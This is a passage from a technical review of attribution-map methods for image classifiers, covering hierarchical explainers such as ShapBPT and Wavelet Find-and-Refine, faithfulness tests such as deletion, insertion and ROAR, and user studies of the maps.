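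An outside test gave a different ranking. In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) explained a ResNet-50's classifications of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The Partition explainer scored better than ShapBPT on deletion (0.066 against 0.125, where lower is better) and slightly better on insertion (0.734 against 0.714, where higher is better). However, it used 5,000 passes to ShapBPT's 1,000, and the two methods replaced hidden pixels differently. The test therefore suggests that rectangles can match colour regions when given more passes, but it doesn't refute the claim that colour regions are more efficient. On tissue images, with roughly equal numbers of passes, neither method was consistently better at locating lesions.

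### Quadrants, edges and whole objects

h-Shap cuts the image into four quadrants and treats them as the players in a small Shapley game. Four players have only 16 combinations, so the program can compute exact Shapley values with 16 forward passes. It then cuts up only the quadrants with high enough values, at a cost of 16 more passes each.

Its guaranteed limit on computation relies on the multiple-instance assumption that an image is positive exactly when at least one of its parts is. This is reasonable for a classifier that detects tumour cells, since one visible cell should be enough to make an image positive. Under this assumption, a quadrant with no tumour never changes the output and gets a value of zero, so the method can safely ignore it. If two quadrants each contain a tumour, each gets half the credit.

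The assumption fails when the classifier needs several things together. If it recognises a boat only on water, separating the boat from the water may leave no quadrant that it classifies as positive. Rashid and colleagues left h-Shap out of their comparison because it handles only yes-or-no outputs.

Fixed quadrants can also cut through a target. When Danese and colleagues shifted a target relative to the cuts by up to half its width, h-Shap's score for ranking target pixels above their surroundings fell from 0.885 to 0.522.

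O-Shap, by Zhou and colleagues, draws its smallest regions along edges in the picture. It then runs the classifier on each region alone, with everything else set to a mean value, and merges neighbours that get similar scores. These merges form a tree that, unlike ShapBPT's, depends on the classifier. Finally, O-Shap computes Owen values over the tree.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the saving with 50 features, for which exact Shapley values need $2^{50}$ evaluations. If the features form two groups, each with five subgroups of five features, their formula gives

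$$2^{2+5+5}=2^{12}=4{,}096.$$

This figure is too low for a full map. A direct count gives 1,024 masked images for the Owen value of one feature and 9,724 for all 50, because each of the ten subgroups needs its own set of combinations. Building the tree also takes extra passes. The total is still far smaller than $2^{50}$, so the error hardly affects the argument for grouping.

The timings are less convincing. Zhou and colleagues describe SHAP's running time as exponential in the number of pixels, but in their table it rises from 1.64 to 4.19 seconds as images grow from 32 by 32 to 256 by 256. That is less than a threefold increase for 64 times as many pixels. O-Shap was faster at each size, but its time rose tenfold, from 0.32 to 3.19 seconds.

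More seriously, the merging rule can join a wheel to a patch of sky that touches it, because both may score close to zero for "car" when shown alone. Zhou and colleagues prove that their tree is consistent with the classifier's labels by treating the score of a merged region as the average of its parts' scores. This assumption fails if the network gives a high score only when two parts appear together, because each part may score 0 alone while the pair scores 0.9.

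DSEG-LIME takes its regions from a segmentation model instead. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) mainly used Segment Anything (SAM), a large network trained to outline objects of any kind. SAM often outlines both a car and its doors, so its regions overlap. DSEG-LIME arranges them in a tree, with the doors below the car, and assigns any leftover pixels to the nearest region.

By default, LIME then scores only the largest regions, such as the whole car. A user who wants more detail can ask for a second level. The program keeps the first-level regions, adds the parts of the $k$ most important ones and runs LIME again. This lets the user control granularity directly in terms of recognisable parts, although Knab and colleagues used only the first level in their main experiments.

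The method can't find parts that SAM doesn't outline. It also drops every segment smaller than 500 pixels (about 22 by 22), so it could remove a small printed code of the kind that document classifiers use as a shortcut.

### Searching very large images

Danese and colleagues designed Wavelet Find-and-Refine for images with thousands of pixels on each side, in which a defect or tumour may occupy a tiny area. It searches as follows:

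1. Divide the image into a 4 by 4 grid. Hide each square in turn and record how much the score changes.
2. Select the squares whose change, up or down, is more than a quarter of the largest change at that level.
3. Cut the selected squares into quadrants and hide each quadrant in turn. Repeat until the squares reach the chosen minimum size.
4. Hide 127 random combinations of patches from a 16 by 16 grid, and fit a linear model to rank the areas that the search left coarse.

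The search needs one pass for the original image, 16 for the first squares and four for each square it divides. If it divides at most $k$ squares per level over $\ell$ levels, the cost is

$$N\le 17+4k\ell,\qquad \ell=\left\lceil\log_2\frac{L}{4w}\right\rceil,$$

where $L$ is the width of the image and $w$ the width of the smallest squares. In an image of 8,192 by 8,192 pixels, the first squares are 2,048 pixels wide, and seven halvings bring them down to 16. With $k=4$, the bound is

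$$17+4\times4\times7=129$$

passes. The regression adds 127, for a total of 256. Occlusion with 16-pixel patches would take $1+512^2=262{,}145$ passes, about a thousand times as many. Doubling the image's width adds only 16 passes to this bound, but it roughly quadruples the cost of occlusion.

A value of 4 for $k$ is too low for some images. On tissue images 8,192 pixels wide, the average number of squares that the search divided rose from 3.3 at the first level to 27.4 at the last. With 8-pixel final squares, the method took 559 passes on average, including the regression. Synthetic images of the same size with a single target took about 200. The number of passes therefore depends mostly on how widely the evidence is spread. The search is limited to 2,048 passes, and if the evidence is spread over a whole image, it could reach that limit before the squares are small. None of the searches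 on the tissue images or photographs of industrial parts did.

Hierarchical search can still require many passes or a lot of memory. On one whole tissue slide, h-Shap took 27,968 passes, while Wavelet Find-and-Refine took 458. ShapBPT builds its tree from single pixels, and Danese and colleagues estimated that it would need 1.8 terabytes of memory for the slide.

The wavelets in the name are simple patterns that contrast one part of a square with another. They help the regression describe large areas with few coefficients, but removing them hardly changed the results on large images. The choice of what to put in place of a hidden area mattered more. The method uses the average colours of blocks one sixteenth of the image's width. On photographs of defective products, the search took 98 passes with this fill, compared with 143 with plain grey.

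When the method combines its two results on ordinary images, it gives positive values only to small regions that the search found, and it pushes everything else to zero or below. Danese and colleagues call this a design decision. A negative value outside the highlighted regions therefore doesn't mean that the area counted against the class.

### When hiding a region changes little

The search assumes that a region needs no further division if hiding it barely changes the score. Danese and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail.

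The search works well when each piece of evidence matters separately. One test used artificial models that scored an image by the average or the minimum of its targets' scores. Hiding any target lowers the average, and it also lowers the minimum if all the targets are needed. The search found at least 95.6% of the targets with the average, and 98.8% with the minimum when there were 16 targets.

The assumption fails when evidence is redundant, as when a small patch hides only one of a dog's eyes. Suppose the score for "defective" is 0.9 if either of two scratches is visible and 0.1 otherwise. If the scratches are in different squares of the first grid, hiding any one of the 16 squares leaves the score unchanged, and the search stops without finding either scratch. If both scratches are in the same square, hiding it lowers the score by 0.8, so the search divides that square, but it stops once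 the scratches fall in different subdivisions.

A real network's score rarely stays exactly the same, which can make the problem worse. The threshold is relative to the largest change at each level, so the search may follow an irrelevant square just because it changed the score slightly more than the others.

Danese and colleagues showed the failure on images where one visible target was enough for the classifier. The search located one of two copies of the target in one example and one of four in another, and left the rest in coarse squares. In a larger test with trained networks, Wavelet Find-and-Refine, h-Shap, occlusion and RISE each recovered between 29% and 70% of the copies. A map with one sharp spot may therefore show only one of several places where the classifier found enough evidence.

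ShapBPT is less vulnerable in principle, because it also tests each region while others are hidden. If its first cut separates the two scratches, each half gets

$$\tfrac12(0.9-0.9)+\tfrac12(0.9-0.1)=0.4.$$

Both halves get the same positive value, so both remain candidates for splitting. But the extra combinations double ShapBPT's computation with each level, even when it follows a single region. Wavelet Find-and-Refine avoids this extra computation by hiding only one square at a time during the search, so it misses areas that can substitute for each other. Its 127 random masks hide several areas together, but on an image 8,192 pixels wide, their patches are 512 pixels wide, which is far too coarse to locate a scratch.

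h-Shap hides combinations too, and under its own assumption it should give redundant copies equal credit. Its poor result probably has something to do with its threshold. Danese and colleagues used the recommended setting, which keeps only values above the 70th percentile at each level and so discards most regions even when several contain a target.

Replacing a region may barely change the classifier's output even when the region contains evidence the classifier uses. Positive and negative evidence inside the region may cancel out, as in the Partition explainer. The replacement may also keep information the classifier uses, as mean colours can in LIME. In that case, Wavelet Find-and-Refine will not search the region any further.

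### Regions shaped like objects

ShapBPT and DSEG-LIME draw their regions without using the classifier, so a trained network and one with random weights would get the same set of possible outlines for the same picture. If a region happens to match a dog, the attribution map will have a crisp, dog-shaped edge, which a reader may take as a sign that the network recognised the whole dog.

Suppose a dog covers 2,000 pixels and the classifier uses only 100 of them, around the nose. If the method gives the whole dog one value, the map overlaps perfectly with a human outline of the dog. A map that marked exactly the 100 pixels would get an overlap score of only 0.05, although it describes the classifier much better. For the same reason, the 24.4% loss when ShapBPT ignored colour shows that colour helps the regions match objects, but not that it helps them match the pixels the classifier uses.

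In one of their three replies, Rashid and colleagues accept that a network may not use the outlined object, but argue that this shouldn't bias the comparison because every method is scored against the same outlines. I don't find this convincing, because a test can use the same outlines for every method and still favour the one whose regions are built to resemble them.

They also point to their artificial model, which uses exactly the outlined object, and call that experiment fully unbiased. The experiment removes the doubt about what the model uses, but it does so by making the evidence object-shaped, so it can't show what happens when the evidence has another shape. A model that used a square lying half on the object and half on the background would be a better test of the worry.

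The best reply is that ShapBPT also did well on insertion and deletion, which don't use human outlines. This matters most for the Swin transformer, where ShapBPT concentrated its attribution on the object while the other methods put much of theirs on the background. This difference alone would prove little, since the network may have used the background, but ShapBPT also had the best insertion and deletion scores. The support is weaker on ResNet-50, where the Partition explainer did better on insertion.

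Knab and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation people find intuitive may not reflect how the classifier works, so they add quantitative tests. They also point out that the segmentation model, SAM, supplies only the regions. LIME still measures how the classifier responds when each region is removed, so a dog that the classifier ignores should get a value near zero even if SAM outlines it neatly.

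Object-shaped regions shouldn't make an object look important if the classifier didn't use it, but they can hide that the classifier used only a small part of an object. They also work badly for evidence that crosses an object's edge, such as the contrast between a boat and the water. A finer level of the tree can reveal the first problem if the tree contains the part the classifier used. Explaining the same image again with rectangles or a plain grid, whose edges don't follow the objects' outlines, helps with the second.

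## Testing whether a map is faithful

Deletion and insertion tests don't need human-drawn outlines of objects, so a method doesn't score well on them just because its regions look like objects. Researchers also test maps by retraining the classifier, randomising its weights and measuring how concentrated the map is. Granularity affects most of these scores, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with the classifier.

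### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels from highest to lowest attribution.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with a fill value such as black, a fixed number at a time.
3. Run the classifier after each step and record the score of the chosen class.
4. Plot the score against the fraction of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve.

If $s_k$ is the score after $k$ of $n$ equal steps, the area is

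$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{s_{k-1}+s_k}{2}.$$

A small area under the deletion curve is good because the score fell early. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. Each step takes one forward pass.

The gaps between methods can be small. On ResNet-50, Petsiuk and colleagues reported deletion areas of 0.108 for RISE, 0.122 for LIME, 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for occlusion. The insertion areas ranged from 0.727 for RISE to 0.662 for occlusion.

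### How granularity changes the score

For example, an image of 16 pixels might have two that carry all the evidence. Each adds 0.4 to the score, so the full image scores 0.8. Both pixels lie in the same block of four.

If a pixel-level map ranks the two evidence pixels first, removing them lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.4 and then to 0, which gives an area of $(0.6+0.2)/16=0.05$. A coarser map gives the whole block one value, so the test has to break the ties. If it breaks them at random, each evidence pixel is equally likely to be removed at any of the first four steps. The expected area is then 0.10, which is twice as large and therefore worse, even though the coarse map found the right block.

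If the test deletes four pixels at a time, its first step removes the same evidence for both maps, and both score 0.10. The last column below shows how larger steps hide the difference between the maps.

| Map | One pixel at a time | Four at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks both evidence pixels first | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Gives the whole block one value | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Ranks one evidence pixel first and the rest at random | 0.225 | 0.26 |
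| Ranks all pixels at random | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The third row shows a noisy fine map. It places one evidence pixel perfectly but misses the other, and it scores much worse than the coarse map. Small units therefore improve the deletion score only if the method can rank them accurately.

Ties matter more in practice than this example suggests. In a LIME map with 50 superpixels, each superpixel contains about 1,000 tied pixels. Many sorting programs break ties by position, usually starting from the top left. In the small example, that could give the block map anything from 0.05 to 0.15, depending on where in the block the evidence lies. An enlarged Grad-CAM map has few ties, but interpolation determines the order of pixels within each cell.

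In the example, the insertion area is 0.8 minus the deletion area because the two pixels contribute independently. The tests differ when evidence is redundant. Suppose the score is 0.8 if either pixel is visible and 0 if neither is. A map that ranks one of them first and the other last gets an insertion area of 0.775, the best possible. Its deletion area is also 0.775, far worse than the 0.075 of a map that ranks both first. A map that shows only one of two sufficient pieces of evidence can therefore pass the insertion test and fail the deletion test.

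When the test is run pixel by pixel, a fine map can get a low deletion area by highlighting pixels whose removal creates artefacts that disrupt the network. A similar problem led Fong and colleagues to use smooth masks. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to draw maps with good deletion and insertion scores. They warn that training it on single pixels would let it exploit high-frequency artefacts, so they hid grid squares between 8 and 32 pixels wide during training.

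### Fill values, classes and unfamiliar images

The result also depends on which class's score the test tracks. Tracking the predicted class tests an explanation of the classifier's decision, while tracking the true class can test why it missed the right answer. Schinagl and colleagues report both, and the areas are lower for the true class. Grad-CAM's deletion area, for example, was 0.286 for the predicted class and 0.269 for the true one. This doesn't mean the maps for the true class are better, because when the classifier is wrong, the true class's score starts low and can't fall as far.

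The fill value causes more trouble, because blacking out part of a photograph both removes information and produces a picture unlike any in the training data. The score may fall for either reason. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, and the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained from scratch on pictures with 90% of the pixels missing reached 63.53%, so the pictures still held most of the information needed for classification, but the original network couldn't use it.

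### A case study on breast MRI

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured the effect of the fill on a medical classifier that labels a three-dimensional scan of one breast as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The classifier is a vision transformer, which divides the scan into patches and combines information from them with learned weights called attention.

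The study compared seven ways of making a map and four ways of removing patches. The black fill was ten standard deviations below the average intensity and the white fill was ten above, both outside the range of any test scan. A third fill used the lowest intensity in the scan. The fourth method, attention masking, makes the transformer ignore the patch, so it needs no fill. The deletion areas below include those for Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention weights with gradients across the layers.

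| Map | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black fill, Grad-CAM barely beats random order and HiResCAM does slightly worse. With attention masking, both do far better than random order. Black patches probably disrupt the network so badly that the order of removal hardly matters. All the black-fill areas are close to one third, the confidence a three-class classifier would have if it were guessing.

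In Poolpol and colleagues' results, the fill mainly changes how far each method scores above chance. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout are the best two methods in every column, and where their order changes, the difference is well within the confidence intervals. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the fill. The rest of the ranking is uncertain, partly because the paper gives two values, 0.412 and 0.445, for the same method (GMAR-L1) under attention masking.

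The ranking also depended on other choices in the protocol. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM, the two leading methods, tied at 0.336 over the whole deletion curve. Over the first 30%, Gradient Attention Rollout was slightly ahead (0.110 against 0.117), but Grad-CAM had the better insertion area (0.637 against 0.621). The two methods can get similar scores with noticeably different maps, as they did on scans without a lesion.

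The case study also found that plain attention and Grad-CAM are hard to compare fairly, because plain attention maps are the same whichever class the user asks about, while Grad-CAM explains one class. To correct for this, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient-based method's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients. Grad-CAM's deletion area then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than the last layer's attention (0.407) and close to random order (0.512). Most of Grad-CAM's lead over plain attention therefore seems to come from being class-specific. Poolpol and colleagues acknowledge that the averaged version is only a rough substitute, and averaging may have weakened Grad-CAM in other ways.

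The test set had 116 scans, and the classifier was right on only 57% of them. Poolpol and colleagues rightly reply that a map should reflect what a model does however accurate the model is, but when a classifier's confidence starts low, it has less room to fall, which makes it harder to tell good maps from bad ones. Attention masking also can't be used on an ordinary convolutional network, which has no attention step that could leave a patch out.

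### Retraining the classifier

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", is the response that Hooker and colleagues proposed to unfamiliar images. It works as follows:

1. Make an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 30%, with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the method.
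5. Repeat for other percentages, and train several networks each time to average out chance.

The new network is trained on filled-in images, so the fill is no longer unfamiliar input. Hooker and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the informative ones last. Accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it didn't fall until 75% of the features had been removed and the informative ones began to go.

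On photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy gradient maps, clearly beat it. In a later benchmark, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), Klein, Lüth and colleagues used different tests and did not find that combining maps in this way substantially improved faithfulness.

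ROAR requires a great deal of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on three image collections at five levels of removal, with five networks each, for a total of 1,350 training runs. ROAR also evaluates a different network from the one that the maps explain, and the new network may learn to use evidence that the original did not use. If an image contains two equally good clues and the map marks only the one that the original classifier used, the new network can learn the other, so a faithful map gets a poor score.

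### Why retraining favours blurry maps

ROAR is strongly biased toward maps that remove large connected regions. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) used photographs of 200 kinds of bird to test two "maps" that don't depend on the classifier. One removes scattered random pixels, and the other removes a single random rectangle of the same area.

| Share removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
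|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

By ROAR's standard, the rectangle is a far better explanation because a network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours but not a missing head.

Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps. Blurring uses neither the image nor the classifier, so it can't add information about what the classifier does. It still improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Replacing each value with the highest value nearby improved the score in 74. The results for Grad-CAM were inconclusive, perhaps because its maps are already smooth.

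They also give an example in which a map with no information about the model gets the better ROAR score. Each image has two random pixels, and its label is the value of the first. The original map marks whichever pixel the model treats as important, so removing the marked pixel removes the information about the label only when the map marks the first. If the map instead always marks the first pixel, that information is always removed and the score improves, although the map is now the same for every model.

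Blurring can sometimes improve a map's score legitimately, because evidence tends to cluster and averaging each value in a noisy map with its neighbours may give a more accurate ranking. But that can't explain the rectangles' scores, because the rectangles were random to begin with.

The bias affects comparisons between fine and coarse methods. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation did slightly better on ROAR than its own fine-grained method, but that after smoothing, the fine map did about as well as they did. In the same experiment, which used tiny photographs, removing the 70% of pixels ranked highest by Deep SHAP, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation did not change accuracy. This may be due as much to the scattered dots in these maps as to a failure to find the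 right area.

### Less artificial replacement

ROAD ("remove and debias") replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) lists it among several responses to the problems of filling every removed pixel with one fixed value. ROAD's fill makes the removed areas less conspicuous, so the outline of the mask reveals less about the class and the test can work without retraining. This avoids most of the computation ROAR requires and allows the test to use the same network that the maps explain.

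Smooth filling doesn't remove the preference for large holes, and the preference may have the same cause here. If a map picks out scattered single pixels, averaging the neighbours nearly restores each one, so little information is lost. If it picks out a whole wing, the fill replaces the feathers with a smooth smear, which may also be unlike anything in the training data. In experiments by Song and colleagues, blurring the map improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons, slightly more often than with ROAR.

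A comparison between a fine map and a coarse one would be fairer if the test removed regions of the same shape for both. One way to do this is to average the fine map over the coarse map's units before running the test. This shows which method finds the right regions, but it discards any advantage the fine map has inside them.

### The average confidence drop

Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared Grad-CAM++ with Grad-CAM by the average confidence drop after masking each image with its map, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the score is $Y$ for the original image and $O$ for the masked one, the drop is

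$$100\times\frac{Y-O}{Y}.$$

A small drop is supposed to mean that the map kept what the classifier needed. But a map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect drop of 0%, although it explains nothing.

Less extreme maps benefit from breadth too. In the 16-pixel example, suppose a map gives one evidence pixel the value 1, the other 0.5 and everything else 0. If a half-dimmed pixel contributes half as much, the masked score is 0.6 and the drop is 25%. Taking the square root of every value broadens the map and reduces the drop to about 15%. The order of the pixels hasn't changed, so the deletion area is still 0.05.

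The tests can rank methods differently on real networks. In a comparison by Schinagl and colleagues on one vision transformer, MDA beat ViT-CX on deletion (0.156 against 0.175) and insertion (0.611 against 0.571), but ViT-CX had the better average drop (12.5% against 48.7%).

The conclusions from one study of leaf diseases depend heavily on how one reads these tests. In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small convolutional network to recognise diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd. They compared Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++ on 200 test images and used random order as a control on 50. Grad-CAM++ produced more compact maps.

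| Map | Average drop (lower is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 41.5% | 0.356 | 0.932 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 61.6% | 0.340 | 0.925 |
| Random order | not reported | 0.225 | 0.902 |

Mandal and colleagues judge Grad-CAM more faithful than Grad-CAM++, mainly because of its smaller average drop. But Grad-CAM's maps are broader, so they should get a smaller drop even if they rank the evidence no better. Grad-CAM++ did slightly better on deletion and slightly worse on insertion. Mandal and colleagues also cite the share of images for which confidence rose after masking, which was 0.5% for Grad-CAM and zero for Grad-CAM++, a difference of one image out of 200.

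The deletion result is more worrying, because random order beat both methods. Mandal and colleagues explain that the leaf fills most of the frame and the signs of disease are spread across it, so cutting out one compact region leaves plenty of evidence. This is plausible and fits the contrast with the hand-sign study, where the maps easily beat random order. Random deletion may also have done better because it changes pixels all over the leaf and could disrupt its texture everywhere, while deletion guided by a Grad-CAM map removes one patch and leaves the rest intact.

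They conclude that insertion and the average drop are more informative for such images, and that the maps beat the control on both. But they report no average drop for the control, so only insertion supports the second claim, and only by a small margin. The insertion test started from a blurred picture, and in a separate test this network stayed 90.4% accurate on average over five strengths of blur. If it could already recognise much of the starting picture, almost any order of insertion would have scored well.

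### Randomising the weights

A map that explains a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They first replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the map before and after each step. They also trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the images, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

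Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed the weight test, while guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed it.

Passing a randomisation test is only weak evidence in a method's favour. A program that doesn't use the classifier and draws new random dots each time would produce completely different maps between runs, so it would pass. Binder and colleagues made a related criticism in 2023, showing that uninformative noise maps easily score well on such checks. They also questioned whether failing shows that a method is unfaithful. When only the upper layers are random, the lower ones still respond strongly to the same parts of the image, and strongly active channels will probably still influence the output. A faithful map of the half-randomised network may therefore resemble the map of the original network.

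The choice of task is also disputed. Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that some of the original failures may come from the images used. If the object is the only thing in the picture, a trained and an untrained network can both depend on the same pixels, so the method is not at fault if their maps are similar. This makes the checks unsuitable for ranking methods by how much their maps change, though guided backpropagation is still not a reliable way to tell one class from another.

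Mandal and colleagues applied the weight check to their leaf classifier. After they randomised the output layer and the last stage, the Grad-CAM maps became nearly uniform, so the maps depended on the learned weights and were not just tracing edges. The check can't show whether Grad-CAM or Grad-CAM++ ranked the evidence better, or why both performed worse than random order.

### How far the tests disagree

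Klein and colleagues built the LATEC benchmark to find out how much an evaluation's result depends on the choice of test. It applies 20 metrics to 17 methods. Eleven metrics concern faithfulness, including deletion, insertion and ROAD. Six measure whether a map stays stable under small changes, and three measure how concentrated it is. The benchmark covers 7,560 combinations of metric, method, network and dataset, and its data include three-dimensional scans and point clouds.

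For each method, researchers tested whether metrics of the same type agreed on its rank more closely than random ranks would. For images, the metrics usually did so for KernelSHAP, expected gradients and the SHAP version of DeepLIFT, a method that compares activations with those for a reference input. For occlusion, Score-CAM, plain DeepLIFT and multiplying each pixel by its gradient, the agreement was significant in only about 27% of cases. The significance level was 10%, so random ranks would have passed about a tenth of the time.

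Agreement between metrics can mean that a method scores poorly on all of them. On images, Klein and colleagues found LIME and KernelSHAP weak in faithfulness and heavily dependent on how the user divides the picture. Some of that weakness may come from the tests, because a map with large uniform units scores lower whenever a metric removes less than one unit at a time. Expected gradients ranked among the best for both faithfulness and stability.

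The level of disagreement was similar across networks and datasets, so switching to another classifier is unlikely to resolve it. Klein and colleagues recommend ranking the methods separately on many metrics and reporting the spread of ranks as well as the average. This guards against picking one convenient test, but it helps less with errors that the tests share, such as any caused by hiding pixels, which several of the faithfulness metrics do. Ranks also don't show how much the methods differ, and the benchmark doesn't establish whether even the top method is faithful in absolute terms.

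### Measuring how concentrated a map is

The three concentration metrics in LATEC hardly disagreed at all, and Klein and colleagues found this suspicious. Two common measures of this kind are entropy and the Gini index. Both start by dividing the size of each pixel's attribution by the total, which gives shares $p_i$ that add up to 1. With the $n$ pixels sorted from smallest to largest share, the measures are

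$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\log_2 p_i,\qquad G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(2i-n-1)\,p_i.$$

A concentrated map has low entropy and a high Gini index. Neither formula contains the classifier, so neither can detect a map that points at the wrong place. The 16-pixel example makes this plain, with deletion areas for one pixel at a time and random tie-breaking:

| Map | Entropy (bits) | Gini index | Deletion area |
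|---|---|---|---|
| One irrelevant pixel | 0 | 0.94 | 0.425 |
| The two evidence pixels | 1 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| The whole block of four | 2 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| The same value everywhere | 4 | 0 | 0.40 |

The most concentrated map has the worst deletion area. LATEC found a similar conflict in layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through the network by fixed rules. The method tended to mark very few pixels, which made its maps look simple, but it did poorly on faithfulness. Klein and colleagues attribute this to the maps leaving out important pixels.

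The measures also ignore where the pixels are. Randomly shuffling a map's pixels leaves its entropy and Gini index unchanged, although the result is unreadable. A single hot Grad-CAM cell covers 1,024 pixels and, drawn as a flat square, has an entropy of 10 bits. A map with 500 equal dots scattered over the image has about 9 bits, so it counts as simpler. The Grad-CAM map's entropy would be zero if it were computed on the 49 cells instead of the pixels.

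This explains why LATEC's metrics rated maps from Grad-CAM and related methods as complex, even though Klein and colleagues found them visually more localised and less noisy. They recommend developing new metrics or returning to well-designed user studies.

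## Testing whether people can use a map

In most studies that test attribution maps on people, researchers ask participants which map they like or trust. A few studies have participants use the maps for a task, such as spotting the classifier's mistakes or predicting its next answer. The maps that people like or trust often do little to help them with these tasks.

### Which maps people prefer

Rashid and colleagues compared all three families of methods in a small study. They recruited 20 graduate students who knew machine learning but had not studied explanation methods in depth. Each student looked at four photographs (a butterfly, a ladybug, a street sign and a bench) and ranked four maps of each by how much the maps helped them understand the classifier's prediction. The students did not know which method had made each map.

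| Method | Ranked first | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| SHAP Partition explainer | 6% | 3.24 |

ShapBPT clearly beat the Partition explainer (p = 0.00008), but its leads over Grad-CAM (p = 0.079) and LIME (p = 0.092) were not significant at the usual 0.05 level. Rashid and colleagues were also testing their own method, and they call the study small and preliminary.

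They describe the 80 rankings as independent, but each student supplied four of them. Their significance test seems to allow for this. The mean ranks in the table would give a test statistic of about 51 if all 80 rankings counted separately, but the reported value is 19.56, so the test probably used one combined ranking per person. A bigger limitation is that four photographs are too few to show what people would prefer on others.

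The widest gap in the table is between ShapBPT and the Partition explainer, although both compute Owen values and both had 1,000 forward passes. The main difference is that ShapBPT's regions follow colour, while the Partition explainer's are rectangles. The students later said they liked ShapBPT's maps because they were crisp, with little noise and no blur, but they could not tell whether the classifier had used everything inside the outline.

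Knab and colleagues tested the shape of the regions more directly. They showed 87 online workers 20 photographs, each with five LIME explanations made from different segmentations. They tuned the algorithms to produce similar numbers of segments (about 21 per image on average), so we can learn little about granularity from the comparison. The workers scored each explanation from 1 to 5. DSEG-LIME, which takes its regions from a segmentation model, averaged 4.16, followed by Felzenszwalb's algorithm (3.25), SLIC (3.01), watershed (2.59) and Quick-Shift (1.99). DSEG-LIME got the top score in 1,042 of 1,740 judgements.

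Those five averages add up to exactly 15, as they would if every worker had used each score from 1 to 5 once per photograph. In that case the scores are rankings, and they don't show whether people thought any of the explanations was good.

The workers' preferences also did not match the automatic test results. They preferred Felzenszwalb's regions to watershed's, but LIME did better with watershed's regions on a deletion test, scoring 0.79 compared with 1.49 for Felzenszwalb's (lower is better).

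In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) kept the units at single pixels and changed the classifier. They trained one version normally, a second on images altered to mislead it (adversarial training), and a third with adversarial training plus a layer that blurs the feature maps. 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision looked at plain gradient maps for 20 small images. They rated from 1 to 5 whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. Finally, they chose the most comprehensible of the three versions' maps, shown side by side.

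| Training | Enough information | Trust | Chosen as most comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

The students often called the first kind of map too noisy. Since all three kinds have pixel-sized units, people may dislike fine maps more for their noise than for the size of their units. Even the best maps scored only slightly above the midpoint of the scale.

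Cleaner maps led the students to trust the smoothed network more than the normally trained one, although it was less accurate on ordinary images. On one of the two image collections, the smoothed network was right on 80.8% of unaltered test images and the normally trained one on 90.9%, so the smoothed network was wrong about twice as often. It resists deliberate attacks far better (53.9% against 4.8%), but the students were rating ordinary images.

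### Deciding whether to accept an answer

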